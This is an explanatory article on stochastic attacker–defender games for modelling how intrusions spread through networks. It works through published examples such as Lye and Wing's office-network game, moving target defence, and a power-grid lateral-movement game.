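# Stochastic games between attacker and defender for modelling how threats spread through networks

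## What is a stochastic game, and how does a threat spread through a network?

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of a conflict that unfolds in steps. At each step the game is in some state, and each player chooses a move. The state and the moves together determine what each player gains or loses at that step and how likely each possible next state is. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) introduced the idea for two players with opposed interests. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

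Researchers in computer security adopted the model because an intrusion has a similar structure. The state records what the attacker has gained so far. The attacker tries to gain more, while the defender patches software, monitors machines, cuts connections or takes machines offline. Whether any given attempt succeeds depends partly on chance.

### An intrusion in a small office network

An example office network has a public web server, a database server and employees' workstations. Singhal and Ou (2011) analysed it for NIST, the US standards institute, in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*. On a graph of the network, each machine is a node, and each connection a threat can pass along is an edge. The outside world can also be a node; *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) represents it as a single computer. Firewalls, which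 filter traffic, determine which edges exist. In this office, an outsider can open a connection only to the web server. The web server and the workstations can both reach the database server, and employees can browse the web from their workstations.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner of a machine never intended. An exploit is a technique that uses the flaw, and a compromise occurs when the attacker gains some control over the machine as a result. In Singhal and Ou's example, the workstations run a vulnerable web browser. The attacker sets up a malicious page and tricks a secretary into visiting it, and the exploit lets the attacker run programs on the secretary's workstation. The database server also has a vulnerability. The attacker could not connect to it from outside, but the workstation can, so the attacker uses a second exploit from there to gain full control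 of the database server.

This progress from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, notes that not every step requires a software flaw. Attackers may log in with legitimate passwords and use the operating system's built-in tools, which can be harder to notice.

An attack graph is a map of such chains. Its nodes are attack stages, such as "the attacker can run programs on the workstation", and the exploits that lead from one stage to another. Its edges connect each exploit to the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates. Organisations have traditionally asked a red team, a group of security professionals, to attack their network to find out how deep an intruder could get. According to NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016), this works but takes a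 lot of time and labour, whereas software can build an attack graph from scans of the machines.

Singhal and Ou then attach a probability to each attack step: 0.8 that a careless employee opens the malicious page, 0.9 that the browser exploit then works, and 0.6 that the database exploit works. The whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432. The more obvious route, through the web server, has a probability of only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because the web server's flaw is harder to exploit. These figures are rough, because the exploit probabilities come from a three-level rating of how complex each attack is, and the analyst has to estimate the 0.8.

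However, the calculation does not account for the attacker choosing a route based on the defences, or the defender choosing defences based on the likely route.

### A game with one step

Suppose the attacker already holds a workstation and has time for one attempt, on either the database server or the web server. The defender has enough staff to guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded server fails. A successful attack on the database server causes six hours of recovery work for the defender, and one on the web server causes three. Lye and Wing also measure damage mostly by the administrator's recovery time. The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, so one table of losses describes the whole game.

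| Hours lost | Defender guards database server | Defender guards web server |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes database server | 0 | 6 |
| Attacker strikes web server | 3 | 0 |

Each side does badly if it always makes the same choice, because its opponent can predict it. If the defender always guards the database server, the attacker takes the web server and the defender loses three hours. The defender loses six hours by always guarding the web server. An attacker who always picks the same target gains nothing, because the defender guards it.

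Both players do better with a mixed strategy, choosing their moves with fixed probabilities. If the defender guards the database server with probability q, the average loss is 6(1 − q) hours from an attack there and 3q hours from an attack on the web server. Both losses equal two hours at q = 2/3. If the attacker strikes the database server with probability 1/3, the average loss is two hours whichever server the defender guards. The attacker therefore strikes the web server twice as often, even though it is less valuable, because the defender usually guards the database server.

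The value of this game is two hours, which is both the highest expected loss the attacker can guarantee and the lowest to which the defender can limit it. By John von Neumann's minmax theorem, these two amounts are equal for every table of this kind, provided the players may randomise. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) restate the theorem in modern form in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. The two mixed strategies are also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The defender has to keep the actual draw secret but can reveal the probabilities, because an attacker who knows that the database server is guarded two times in three still cannot expect to cause a loss of more than two hours.

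### From one step to many

The one-step game leaves out what happens next, and an attacker often wants a machine mainly for what it lets them reach later. A Markov decision process, the subject of Eilon Solan's textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, has a single decision-maker who sees the current state, picks an action and collects a payoff. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The decision-maker looks for a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the payoff over all the steps, not just the next one.

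Add a second player, with moves of their own and opposite interests, and the result is Shapley's stochastic game. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*, give its parts a simple reading for a network:

- The players are an attacker and a defender.
- A state, s, records which nodes the attacker has compromised. Three nodes, each either safe or compromised, make 2³ = 8 states.
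- The actions are the moves open to each player. The attacker's move, a, is to attack one node or do nothing, and the defender's move, d, is to defend one node or do nothing.
- The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a, d), gives the probability of each next state s′. It can allow for the help that one compromise gives to another, as when data on one workstation make it easier to break into the rest.
- The one-step payoff, r(s, a, d), is the damage to expect in the present step. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the chance that the attack succeeds by the importance of the node.
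- Something must limit the future. In Shapley's original version, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* sets it out, there is some chance at every step, whatever the players do, that the game ends. Many later authors instead use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which they reduce each later step's damage.

At each step, both players see the state and choose their moves simultaneously. Each then sees the other's move, the defender suffers the damage, and chance determines the next state. The assumption that both players always see the state is a strong one for a network, because intruders hide, and games without it need other methods.

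Future damage can change what the players should do now. Suppose, in the two-server example, that losing the web server opens the way to further machines and so brings another five hours of damage on average from the next step on. In every other case the game still stops after one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five hours count as 4.5 now, and the web server's entry in the table rises from 3 to 7.5. By the same arithmetic as before, the defender should now guard the web server with probability 5/9, up from 1/3, and the value of the game rises from 2 hours to about 3.3. The web server gets more protection because of its position in the network, as what is stored on it is worth no more than before. The five hours were an assumption here. In a full game they depend on how both players will act later, and Shapley also found a procedure that works out such figures for all the states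 together.

### Strategies that look only at the present state

In a game of many steps, a strategy could depend on everything that has happened so far. Three nodes give eight states and four moves for each player, so there are 131,072 conceivable histories by the time the players make their third move. A complete plan would need an instruction for each one. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so it needs eight mixed choices, one for each state. The defender uses the same mixed choice whenever the network returns to a given state.

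Shapley proved that in his games both players have optimal stationary strategies. Solan's chapter gives the intuition, which is easiest to see with a single player. Two histories that end in the same state leave the player with the same future moves, payoffs and probabilities. If a plan acts differently after the two histories, the player can use the better continuation in both cases and lose nothing. Repeating this for all histories makes the plan stationary.

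The one difference a second player makes is that players may need to randomise. A lone decision-maker never needs to, because there is always an optimal stationary rule that assigns a single action to each state. An opponent can predict such a rule, and the two-server game shows how much a player can lose by being predictable.

### Why the total damage stays finite

If a game can go on forever, the total damage can be unlimited, and the players then can't compare strategies because the damage may add up to infinity under both good and bad defences. A chance of ending after each step prevents this. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives a bound on the expected total damage. Let M be the largest damage possible in one step and e the smallest chance that the game ends after a step. The first step does at most M damage. The second takes place with probability at most 1 − e, so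 it adds at most (1 − e)M to the expected total, the third adds at most (1 − e)²M, and so on. These limits sum to M/e. If no step can do more than six hours of damage and the chance of ending is never below one in ten, the expected total cannot exceed 60 hours.

Discounting leads to the same series with γ in place of 1 − e, and the bound becomes M/(1 − γ). Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that one can read the discounting as a chance of stopping. A factor of 0.9 has the same effect on the expected total as a one-in-ten chance, after every step, that play is over. For a network, the end of play might mean that the defender has shut the intruder out for good, or that the intruder has given up. (Readers who go to the mathematical literature should watch the notation. Attia and Oliu-Barton, like Solan, write λ for the weight on the present, which is 1 − γ, and they multiply the total by λ. Their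 values are therefore averages per step, and one has to divide by λ to get the total damage.)

The value of γ can change which action is best. In one of Solan's examples, a safe action gives a payoff of 5 at every step. A risky action gives 10 for two steps, followed by a 90% chance of entering a state where the payoff is −100 at every step from then on. The risky action is better only if γ is below about 0.22, meaning that the decision-maker gives the next step less than a quarter of the weight of the current one. Similarly, an analyst who sets γ too low for a network will recommend keeping a vulnerable server in service because it is useful this week.

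### What an opponent adds

A spreading model without an opponent is a special case of the game. Abraham Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that if both players use fixed stationary strategies, the states form a Markov chain, a random process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. If only the attacker's strategy is fixed, the defender faces a Markov decision process and can look for the best reply to that strategy. In the full game, neither strategy is fixed in advance, so each player must anticipate the other's choice.

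Anticipating the attacker matters when there is more than one route to the target. In another of Singhal and Ou's examples, a malicious user at a workstation has three routes to full control of a database server, two of them through a file server. Blocking one kind of remote login to the file server closes one route, but an attacker who finds it closed will take another. A defender who expects this will consider where the attacker would go next before deciding what to block.

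The original two-server table shows how much it matters whether attackers adapt. Suppose past records show attackers striking the two servers equally often. A defender who assumes this pattern is fixed will always guard the database server and expect to lose 1.5 hours per attack, which is less than the game's value of two. But if attackers notice, they will all go to the web server, and the loss will double to three hours. The equilibrium strategy has an expected loss of two hours whichever server they attack. Against something that does not adapt, such as a self-spreading program that picks its targets at random, the fixed forecast is right and the equilibrium strategy loses an extra half hour per attack. Whether a defender should accept that extra loss for protection against an opponent who watches and adjusts depends on who is attacking.

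## Who plays, what counts as a state, and which moves are allowed?

To solve a stochastic game, an analyst must first define its players, its states and the moves available in each state. Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues (2016), in *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications*, count all of these among the assumptions behind a game model. Because the network alone doesn't determine them, two analysts modelling the same small office could define 18 states or four billion, and their games might lead to different advice.

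### Eighteen states out of four billion

Lye and Wing's example network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation, behind a router and a firewall. An outsider can reach only the web server directly. The attacker may want to deface the public website, flood the internal network with traffic until it stops working, or steal data.

For each machine, the state lists the programs running there, including malicious ones. It also records whether the attacker has taken over a user account and whether they have stolen or corrupted data. The state also includes the traffic on each of four links, at one of four levels from idle to full. With 63 combinations of programs, each machine has 63 × 2 × 2 = 252 possible conditions, so the whole network has 252³ × 4⁴, or about four billion, possible states. Lye and Wing wrote out the steps of the three attacks by hand and kept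 only the 18 states they needed.

Limiting the game to 18 states makes it solvable but leaves out some plausible attacks. None of the states has all three machines compromised, although the state record could represent this. The model can't represent an attacker who compromises the file server and then the workstation.

The attacker has ten moves besides doing nothing. They include attacking the web program or the file-transfer program on the public server, defacing the website, cracking the main password of the file server or the workstation, copying data, and installing a sniffer, which picks up passwords as they cross the network. The administrator has seven moves, mostly repairs such as removing a compromised account and restarting a program, plus installing or removing a sniffer detector. None of the seven cuts a path or removes a node. When the administrator cannot see that an account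 is compromised, Lye and Wing allow the administrator no moves, which is a crude way to represent a hidden attacker.

Payoffs are measured in minutes of the administrator's work. Removing a compromised account and restarting the web program takes 10 minutes, and a defaced website counts as 99. Stolen data counts as 999, a number chosen to show severity because no repair can undo the theft. The game is general-sum because the attacker's gain from a move does not always equal the administrator's loss.

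To find an equilibrium, Lye and Wing solved a nonlinear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns multiply each other. The unknowns are both players' probabilities in every state and a candidate value, uₖ(s), for each player k in each state s. The program minimises

Σₖ Σₛ [ uₖ(s) − rₖ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) uₖ(s′) ]

where rₖ(s) is player k's expected payoff in the present step and P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving to s′, both averaged over the two mixed strategies. The bracket is the gap between the candidate value and what the strategies earn, counting the discounted future. The constraints require that no single move, against the opponent's strategy, earns more than the candidate value. A mixed strategy is an average of single moves, so it cannot earn more either, and the gap is never negative. When the gap is zero in every state, each strategy earns as much as the best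 single move would, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The computation took about 45 minutes on a 600-megahertz PC.

Four situations from the solution show what an administrator would get from it. Values are in minutes.

| State | Attacker | Administrator | Attacker's value | Administrator's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web program hacked | Deface site 0.33, install sniffer 0.10, wait 0.57 | Remove account and restart 0.67, install detector 0.19, wait 0.14 | 197.4 | −206.4 |
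| Sniffer running on web server | Crack file server's or workstation's password, 0.50 each | No useful move | 716.3 | −715.1 |
| File server or workstation hacked | Copy the data 1.00 | No useful move | 1,065.5 | −1,049.2 |
| Flood of traffic beginning | No useful move | Remove virus and account 1.00 | 106.7 | −106.1 |

The sniffer does little damage, but it puts the attacker one step from the private machines. A discount factor of about 0.7 fits the published values. An attempt to crack a password succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns an immediate reward of 50 minutes, so the state is worth about 0.9 × (50 + 0.7 × 1,065.5), or 716 minutes.

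An attacker who has just hacked the web program should deface the site more often than install a sniffer, because the installation works only half the time and the administrator may remove the account before the attacker can use any passwords. Lye and Wing exclude waiting and rescale the other probabilities. The attacker then defaces the site with probability 0.77 and installs a sniffer with probability 0.23, while the administrator removes the account with probability 0.78 and installs a detector with probability 0.22. (They print 0.78 as 0.88 by mistake.) They advise the administrator to remove the account immediately rather than keep playing with the intruder. The rescaled numbers show which active move each side prefers, but they need not form an equilibrium, because each player's best choice also depends on how often the other waits. The game also omits any reward for catching the attacker,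 and including one would make the detector more attractive.

Some of the published strategies are less informative than they look. In several states the solution gives each of three moves a probability of 0.33, mostly because Lye and Wing padded short lists of moves with extra copies of "do nothing". They also discuss only the one equilibrium they found. This matters because a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum game, can have equilibria with different values, and the administrator cannot tell which one the attacker has in mind.

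### How quickly the number of states grows

A player can ignore the past only if the state records everything in it that affects the future, but each detail recorded about a machine multiplies the number of states.

| What the state records | 3 machines | 20 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's current machine | 3 | 20 | 100 |
| Each machine safe or compromised | 8 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
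| Each machine at one of four levels | 64 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The middle row gives 2ⁿ states for n machines, and the three-node game of Nguyen and colleagues uses a record of this kind. Four levels per machine give 4ⁿ states. *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory* (2019) uses four: no access, remote access, full control and leaked data. To keep the list of states short, a greedy procedure, which takes the best-looking option at each turn, selects the most dangerous ones because attackers are expected to push towards them. But the milder states it drops may be the ones in which a defender can still stop the attack with little effort.

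*Network Security Situation Assessment Method Based on Markov Game Model* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes each machine's state by how well it is working, what protects it and what kind of attack it is under. If each of these had only four possible values, one machine would have 64 possible states and three machines would have 262,144. The extra detail is useful because the same attack can succeed on an unprotected machine and fail on a protected one.

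*Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) reduces the state to two counts: how far the attacker has got, and how many attack moves the defender has observed. If each count runs from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 states, however many machines the network has. A count is enough if the machines are interchangeable. In the paper's example, an attacker searches N addresses for K vulnerable machines. Once it has found i of them, the chance of hitting another is (K − i)/(N − i), regardless of which ones it has found. A count is not enough in an office where only the workstations can reach the database server, because the attacker's next moves depend on which machines it holds. The second count lets the defender learn, since the chance of stopping the next move can rise with the number already observed.

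### A cloud network in four states

An attack graph is a more systematic way to choose states than writing out scenarios by hand. Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues (2018) use one in *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense*. Their attacker starts with an ordinary user's access to a directory server, which holds information about a network's users, and wants full control of a file server. After exploiting a flaw on the directory server, the attacker can attack the file server directly or take over the web server first.

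Every condition in the attack graph, such as the presence of a flaw or a level of access, must belong to exactly one state, so the game neither misses a known flaw nor counts one twice. In this example, grouping the conditions gives four states: the start, the directory server taken, the web server taken as well, and the goal reached. An analyst could put the whole attack graph into one state, but the game would then no longer show the order of the attack.

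At each step, the attacker can exploit a flaw listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), or do nothing. The defender can place a detector for one of these attacks or place none. Running every detector at once would use computing power that the cloud company could sell to customers. A fixed placement would be predictable, so the defender chooses a new one at random at each step, which is called moving target defence.

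The game is zero-sum. Once the attacker has the directory server, the rewards to the attacker are as follows.

| | No detector | Detector for web server | Detector for file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack web server | 7 | −5 | 10 |
| Attack file server | 10 | 10 | −7 |

The 7 and the 10 in the first column are impact scores from a public rating system for software flaws. The detectors cost the defender 2 and 3 points in performance. An attack on the web server with the file server's detector running therefore brings 7 + 3 = 10, while the right detector turns a loss of 7 into a gain of 7 − 2 = 5 for the defender. (By the same rule, attacking the file server while the detector watches the web server should bring 12, but the published table has 10.)

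With a discount factor of 0.8, the best defence in this state is to watch the web server with probability 0.547 and the file server with probability 0.453. At the start, the defender runs no detector 40.4% of the time and watches the directory server otherwise. When only the file server remains to be captured, the defender always watches it. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that a defender can save resources near the entry points but should prioritise security close to the goal.

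They compared this strategy with two simpler ones, the best fixed placement and a uniformly random one. The computed strategy did better, and its advantage grew as the discount factor approached one. They also built a small network from virtual machines used in a cyber defence competition. In one part of it, the defender could run two of five possible detectors, so there were ten possible pairs, and the computed strategy again gave better values than random placement. Both comparisons use values calculated from the game, where the computed strategy has the best guarantee by definition, so the results show how much worse a simple rule would do if the model were right.

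In a companion study, *Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling* (2018), the same group made every virtual machine a state. The study reports that, with countermeasures on half of the vulnerable states, the attacker's reward was 30 under the strategic defence and about 65 under a naive one. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) reuses the basic design for an attacker who uses a neural network to find the shortest route to the target. The attacker still exploits catalogued flaws and the defender still places detectors.

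The number of moves can be as much of a problem as the number of states. There are ten ways to choose two detectors from five, but 184,756 ways to choose ten from twenty. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that splitting the network into smaller states may not always be practical.

### Who moves first, and which moves are left

The players in these games choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's current choice, even if they act at different times. The table above shows how much this matters if the players play it for a single round and ignore the future.

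With simultaneous moves, the defender's best mix is to watch the web server 50% of the time, watch the file server 45% of the time and run no detector 5% of the time. The expected loss is then 2.35 points whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can see the detector before choosing, the loss is 10 points, because every column contains a 10. If the defender sees the attack coming and can place the detector in time, the attacker does best to do nothing, and the loss is zero. The same rewards therefore give three different losses, depending only on what each player knows when choosing. Simultaneous moves suit a detector whose position the attacker cannot check in advance. Letting the attacker move second is more realistic for a service that is visibly offline.

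In an alternating game, each player sees the other's last move. The state has to record whose turn it is and anything about that move that still matters, which increases the number of states. But neither player needs to randomise, because neither has to guess a hidden choice.

(The single round also shows an oddity of the zero-sum assumption. With simultaneous moves, the attacker's best mix is to do nothing 73% of the time, because the defender's spending on detectors counts as the attacker's gain. Few intruders would see it that way.)

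The available moves can also change during the game. In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022), the attacker starts with three flaws to exploit, and the defender can protect any one of them with a honey-patch, a repair that leads the attacker to a decoy. Either player may also do nothing, so each has four moves. After the attacker tries the first flaw, that flaw disappears from both players' lists, leaving each with three moves, and later two. The number of combinations therefore falls from 16 to 9 to 4. This keeps the game small, but an attacker whose first attempt failed cannot retry the same flaw with a better exploit.

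### Following one intruder through a power company

*A Markov Game Theoritic Approach for Power Grid Security* (Kamdem, Kamhoua and colleagues, 2017) uses the attacker's current machine as the state. The game starts after the defender has detected the attacker, who is moving from machine to machine towards the systems that control the grid. Each edge between two machines represents a flaw in an application on one that the attacker can reach from the other, so two machines can have several edges between them.

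*Security Games for Cyber Resilient Bulk Power Systems*, by Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty, describes the game more fully. At each step the attacker picks an edge to follow, and the defender shuts down one vulnerable application. The shutdown cuts every edge in the network that depends on that application, so it blocks more than a single path cut would, but the machines stay online with their other services. If the attacker has picked one of the edges just cut, the attempt fails and the attacker stays put. Otherwise it succeeds. The two players' choices fully determine the outcome, whereas in the cloud game an unmonitored attack on the directory server works only half the time.

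The attacker earns 25 points for reaching an office machine and 100 for reaching a machine in the control system, minus 1 to 9.6 points for the effort of exploiting the flaw. Reaching a control server through the easiest kind of flaw therefore earns 99 points, and the attacker loses 1 point if an attempt of the same kind is blocked.

Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty illustrate the game with 20 machines in four layers and six vulnerable applications. The attacker enters the outermost layer and then reaches the office network. The defender's third shutdown blocks one attempt, but the attacker gets into the third layer at the next step. By then the defender has shut down four applications, and the attacker, one layer short of the control system, has no usable edge left.

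The state must also record which applications are still running, or an application that the defender had shut down would be available again at the next step. The attacker has 21 possible positions, including the starting point outside the network, and there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of running applications, so there are at most 1,344 states. Recording whether each of the 20 machines is safe or compromised would require over a million states, even before adding the applications.

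Tracking only the attacker's current position reduces the number of states because the game doesn't record where the attacker has been. In the illustration the attacker counts as isolated, but an intruder who still controlled the earlier machines could return to one and look for an application that was still running. A game that tracks a single position omits these second attempts, so it can underestimate the damage. It also can't represent an intruder who works from two machines at once. The lateral movement game in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) tracks the full set of infected machines, and at every step the attacker can start a new path to the target from any of them. A single position describes an intruder moving with one employee's stolen login better than it describes a self-spreading program that leaves a working copy on every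 machine.

Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty also simulated a network of 100 machines, 26 of them in the control system. In 100 trials, they compared a defender who shut down applications at random with one who used the game's strategy. The slides label the results sparsely, but they seem to show that 21% of attacks ended in the control system against the random defender and 11% against the strategic one. With so few trials, the difference of ten attacks could be partly due to chance. The average time to reach the control system was almost the same, 4.7 and 4.5, so the strategy appears to have stopped more attacks without slowing down those that got through.

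The payoffs do not penalize the defender for shutting down an application. The defender can therefore keep shutting applications down until the attacker cannot proceed, but a power company could not operate that way for long.

### Teams of attackers and ordinary users

All three games have a single attacker, although groups carry out many intrusions. Lye and Wing note that a single player can represent a team, with each member's actions treated as separate actions of that player. Li and colleagues merge all attackers into one team and all defenders into another, and each team makes one overall decision per step. Valizadeh and van Dijk treat the controller of a network of hijacked machines and the machines themselves as one adversary.

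Merging several attackers into one player is reasonable when they share a goal and can coordinate. If they are rivals, merging exaggerates the danger. In a zero-sum game, however, a defence that limits the damage from the merged attacker also limits the rivals' total damage, because the merged attacker could copy whatever they do. Merging also keeps the game to two players, so the minmax theorem gives it a single value, which games with three independent players generally lack.

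Merging several attackers into one player does not reduce the number of moves. Ten attackers with three moves each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves. The number also grows quickly when a single attacker can strike several places at once, as in the smart-grid game in *A Stochastic Game Approach to Cyber-Physical Security with Applications to Smart Grid* by Guo, Gong and colleagues. An attacker who could hit up to three of 20 nodes in a step would have 1,351 options, including not attacking, compared with 21 for an attacker limited to one node.

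Some models add the network's ordinary users as a third player. *A Markov game approach to cyber security* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2007) does this and simulates two-stage attacks on a network of 269 computers. Users want as much service as they can get at little cost, and as players they can react to the defence. If the defender blocks the file server, for example, they might start sending files by email and open a route that the defender had not considered.

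Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Network Security Situation Awareness and Dynamic Game*, start from the same three parties but leave out the users, on the grounds that their behaviour has little effect on the outcome. The defender's costs in their threat-propagation game still include the loss of service that a protective measure causes, so inconvenience to users counts against a drastic defence, but the game cannot model users trying to get around it.

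## How do the transition rules make one compromise lead to another?

After defining the players, states and moves, the analyst must specify how likely each next state is. This transition rule makes a threat spread in the model. If compromising the workstation did not change how hard the database server was to break into, the game would only be a series of separate break-ins. The three-node game of Nguyen and colleagues is small enough to work through number by number, although they chose the numbers for illustration.

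### Healthy nodes protect each other

In this game, a healthy node supports other nodes against attack until the attacker compromises it. For example, an intruder can't use the data on a workstation against other machines while the workstation is healthy.

Nguyen and colleagues represent support as a graph with edge weights between 0 and 1. A node's total support, h, is the sum of the support it gets from all nodes that are still healthy, including itself.

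| Support from | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Node 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total while all are healthy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An attack on an undefended node succeeds with probability 0.7 if the node has no support and 0.4 if it has full support. For a defended node the figures are 0.5 and 0.2. Between these extremes the probability falls in a straight line:

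- undefended node: 0.7 − 0.3h
- defended node: 0.5 − 0.3h

If node 3 is compromised, node 2 loses the 0.3 of support it received from node 3, so its support drops from 0.8 to 0.5. An attack on node 2 then succeeds with probability 0.55 instead of 0.46 if node 2 is undefended, and 0.35 instead of 0.26 if it is defended. The next table gives both probabilities, undefended first, for every case in which a compromise changes them.

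| Already compromised | Attack on node 1 | Attack on node 2 | Attack on node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Node 2 | 0.46 / 0.26 | – | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Node 3 | 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.35 | – |
| Nodes 2 and 3 | 0.49 / 0.29 | – | – |

The spreading effect is fairly mild. Losing node 3 raises the attacker's chance against node 2 by 0.09, less than half of the 0.2 by which guarding node 2 lowers it. But the effect accumulates, so the order of attack matters. If the defender always guards the wrong node, an attacker who targets node 3, then node 2, then node 1 compromises all three in a row with probability 0.43 × 0.55 × 0.49, or about 11.6%. In the reverse order the probability is 0.40 × 0.46 × 0.43, or about 7.9%, because losing node 1 or node 2 doesn't make the nodes attacked after it easier to compromise.

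An edge in this graph represents the support one node gives another, not a route for the threat. The attacker can strike any node from the first step, and an attack on even a fully supported and defended node succeeds one time in five. Cutting edges to block the threat's path therefore makes no sense in this game. Cutting the edge from node 3 to node 2 would make node 2 easier to attack by removing support, and taking node 3 offline would remove as much support from the other nodes as losing it to the attacker.

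### What happens after a failed attack

A successful attack adds one node to those already compromised. After a failed attack, there is a 0.2 probability that the defender detects the intruder and restores every node to health. There is a 0.3 probability that the defender shuts the intruder out for good, which ends the game. Otherwise, with probability 0.5, the state stays the same. If every node was already healthy, restoring the network changes nothing, so the state stays the same with probability 0.7.

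Suppose that only node 3 has fallen, the attacker strikes node 2 and the defender is guarding node 1. The attack succeeds with probability 0.55 and fails with probability 0.45, which gives this row of the transition rule:

| Next state | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 2 and 3 compromised | attack succeeds | 0.550 |
| Only node 3 compromised | 0.45 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
| All nodes healthy | 0.45 × 0.2 | 0.090 |
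| Game over | 0.45 × 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Any of the other five states | impossible in one step | 0 |
| Total | | 1.000 |

If the defender had guarded node 2 instead, the four probabilities would have been 0.35, 0.325, 0.13 and 0.195. The complete rule has one row for each combination of state, attacker move and defender move, so it has at most 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 rows.

The chance that the game ends at any given step is never lower than the 0.135 in this row, because no attack is more likely to succeed than one on node 2 after node 3 has fallen. The game therefore needs no discount factor to keep the expected total damage finite. That total is at most M/e, or about 7.4 times the largest damage possible in one step.

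The defender can detect an intruder only when an attack fails or the attacker does nothing, so a loss of support makes the next attack more likely to succeed and the intruder less likely to be caught. Doing nothing carries the same probabilities, 0.2 and 0.3, as a failed attack, so the attacker gains no safety by lying low, a common tactic of real intruders. Restoration happens by chance, and the defender never chooses it and loses no payoff when it occurs. Even after all three nodes have been compromised, the game continues until the defender restores the network, which happens 40% of the time, or ends the game. After a restoration, the attacker starts again from outside.

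### Threats that can only pass to a neighbour

In the office network described at the start, an outsider had no chance of success against the database server until another machine was compromised. A support graph cannot represent this, because support never reduces the chance of success to zero. Many other models use a stricter rule, in which a threat can spread only along an edge from a compromised node to a healthy one. In the threat-propagation game of Guo, Yang and colleagues, for example, the attacker spreads to an uninfected neighbour, and the defender either removes a vulnerability from a node or cuts a path.

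*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses a deterministic version of the neighbour rule. Its network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected (compromised, and the defender knows it), isolated or destroyed. The players take turns, and an attempt to spread succeeds if the target is clean and a compromised or detected neighbour has an edge leading to it. Otherwise it fails.

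In one example game, the attacker starts on the gateway and spreads to the workstation over a forgotten remote-access connection, without touching the web server. The defender inspects the workstation and discovers the intruder, but this doesn't stop the spread, and the attacker moves on to the database. The defender isolates the database only after the attacker has reached it, and the attacker responds by knocking the workstation offline.

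Under this rule, the shape of the network matters a great deal. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained an attacker and a defender against each other by trial and error. On average, 54% of the machines were clean in the original network, which has six edges, compared with 23% in a version with 13 edges. In both networks, the defender could still guarantee that the database and the backup server would never be lost together.

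Chance comes back in the rule that Collins, Paarporn and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networks*, use. The probability that a machine is infected at the next step is

[1 − (1 − α)a] × [x + (1 − x)(1 − Πₖ(1 − ρₖxₖ))]

Here x is 1 if the machine is infected now and 0 if it is clean, and xₖ is the same for its neighbour k. An infected neighbour k passes the threat on in one step with probability ρₖ. If the defender cleans the machine, a is 1, and the cleaning fails with probability α.

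Suppose that a clean machine has two infected neighbours and that each independently passes the threat on with probability 0.3. The machine escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it becomes infected with probability 0.51. Cutting one of the two edges lowers this to 0.3. If the defender instead keeps both edges and cleans the machine in the same step, and cleaning fails one time in ten, the probability is 0.051. An infected machine that nobody cleans stays infected, so recovery here depends on the defender, and each cleaning lowers the defender's payoff.

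The transition probability for a whole network is the product of such probabilities over all the machines. If three machines become infected with probabilities 0.51, 0.3 and 0.1, all three are infected at the next step with probability 0.0153. Unlike the three-node game, where at most one more node can be compromised at each step, this model allows several new infections at once. It also leaves the attacker nothing to decide, because every infected machine tries every edge at every step. This is reasonable for a self-spreading program, but modelling an intruder who picks targets would require making the ρₖ depend on the attacker's move.

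In *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model*, Collins, Gherna and colleagues (2025) add a node that represents the outside world. This node is always compromised, and the defender can't clean it. An infection can therefore start again after the defender has cleaned every machine, much as the attacker in the three-node game can start again after a restoration.

### Infection rates and average behaviour

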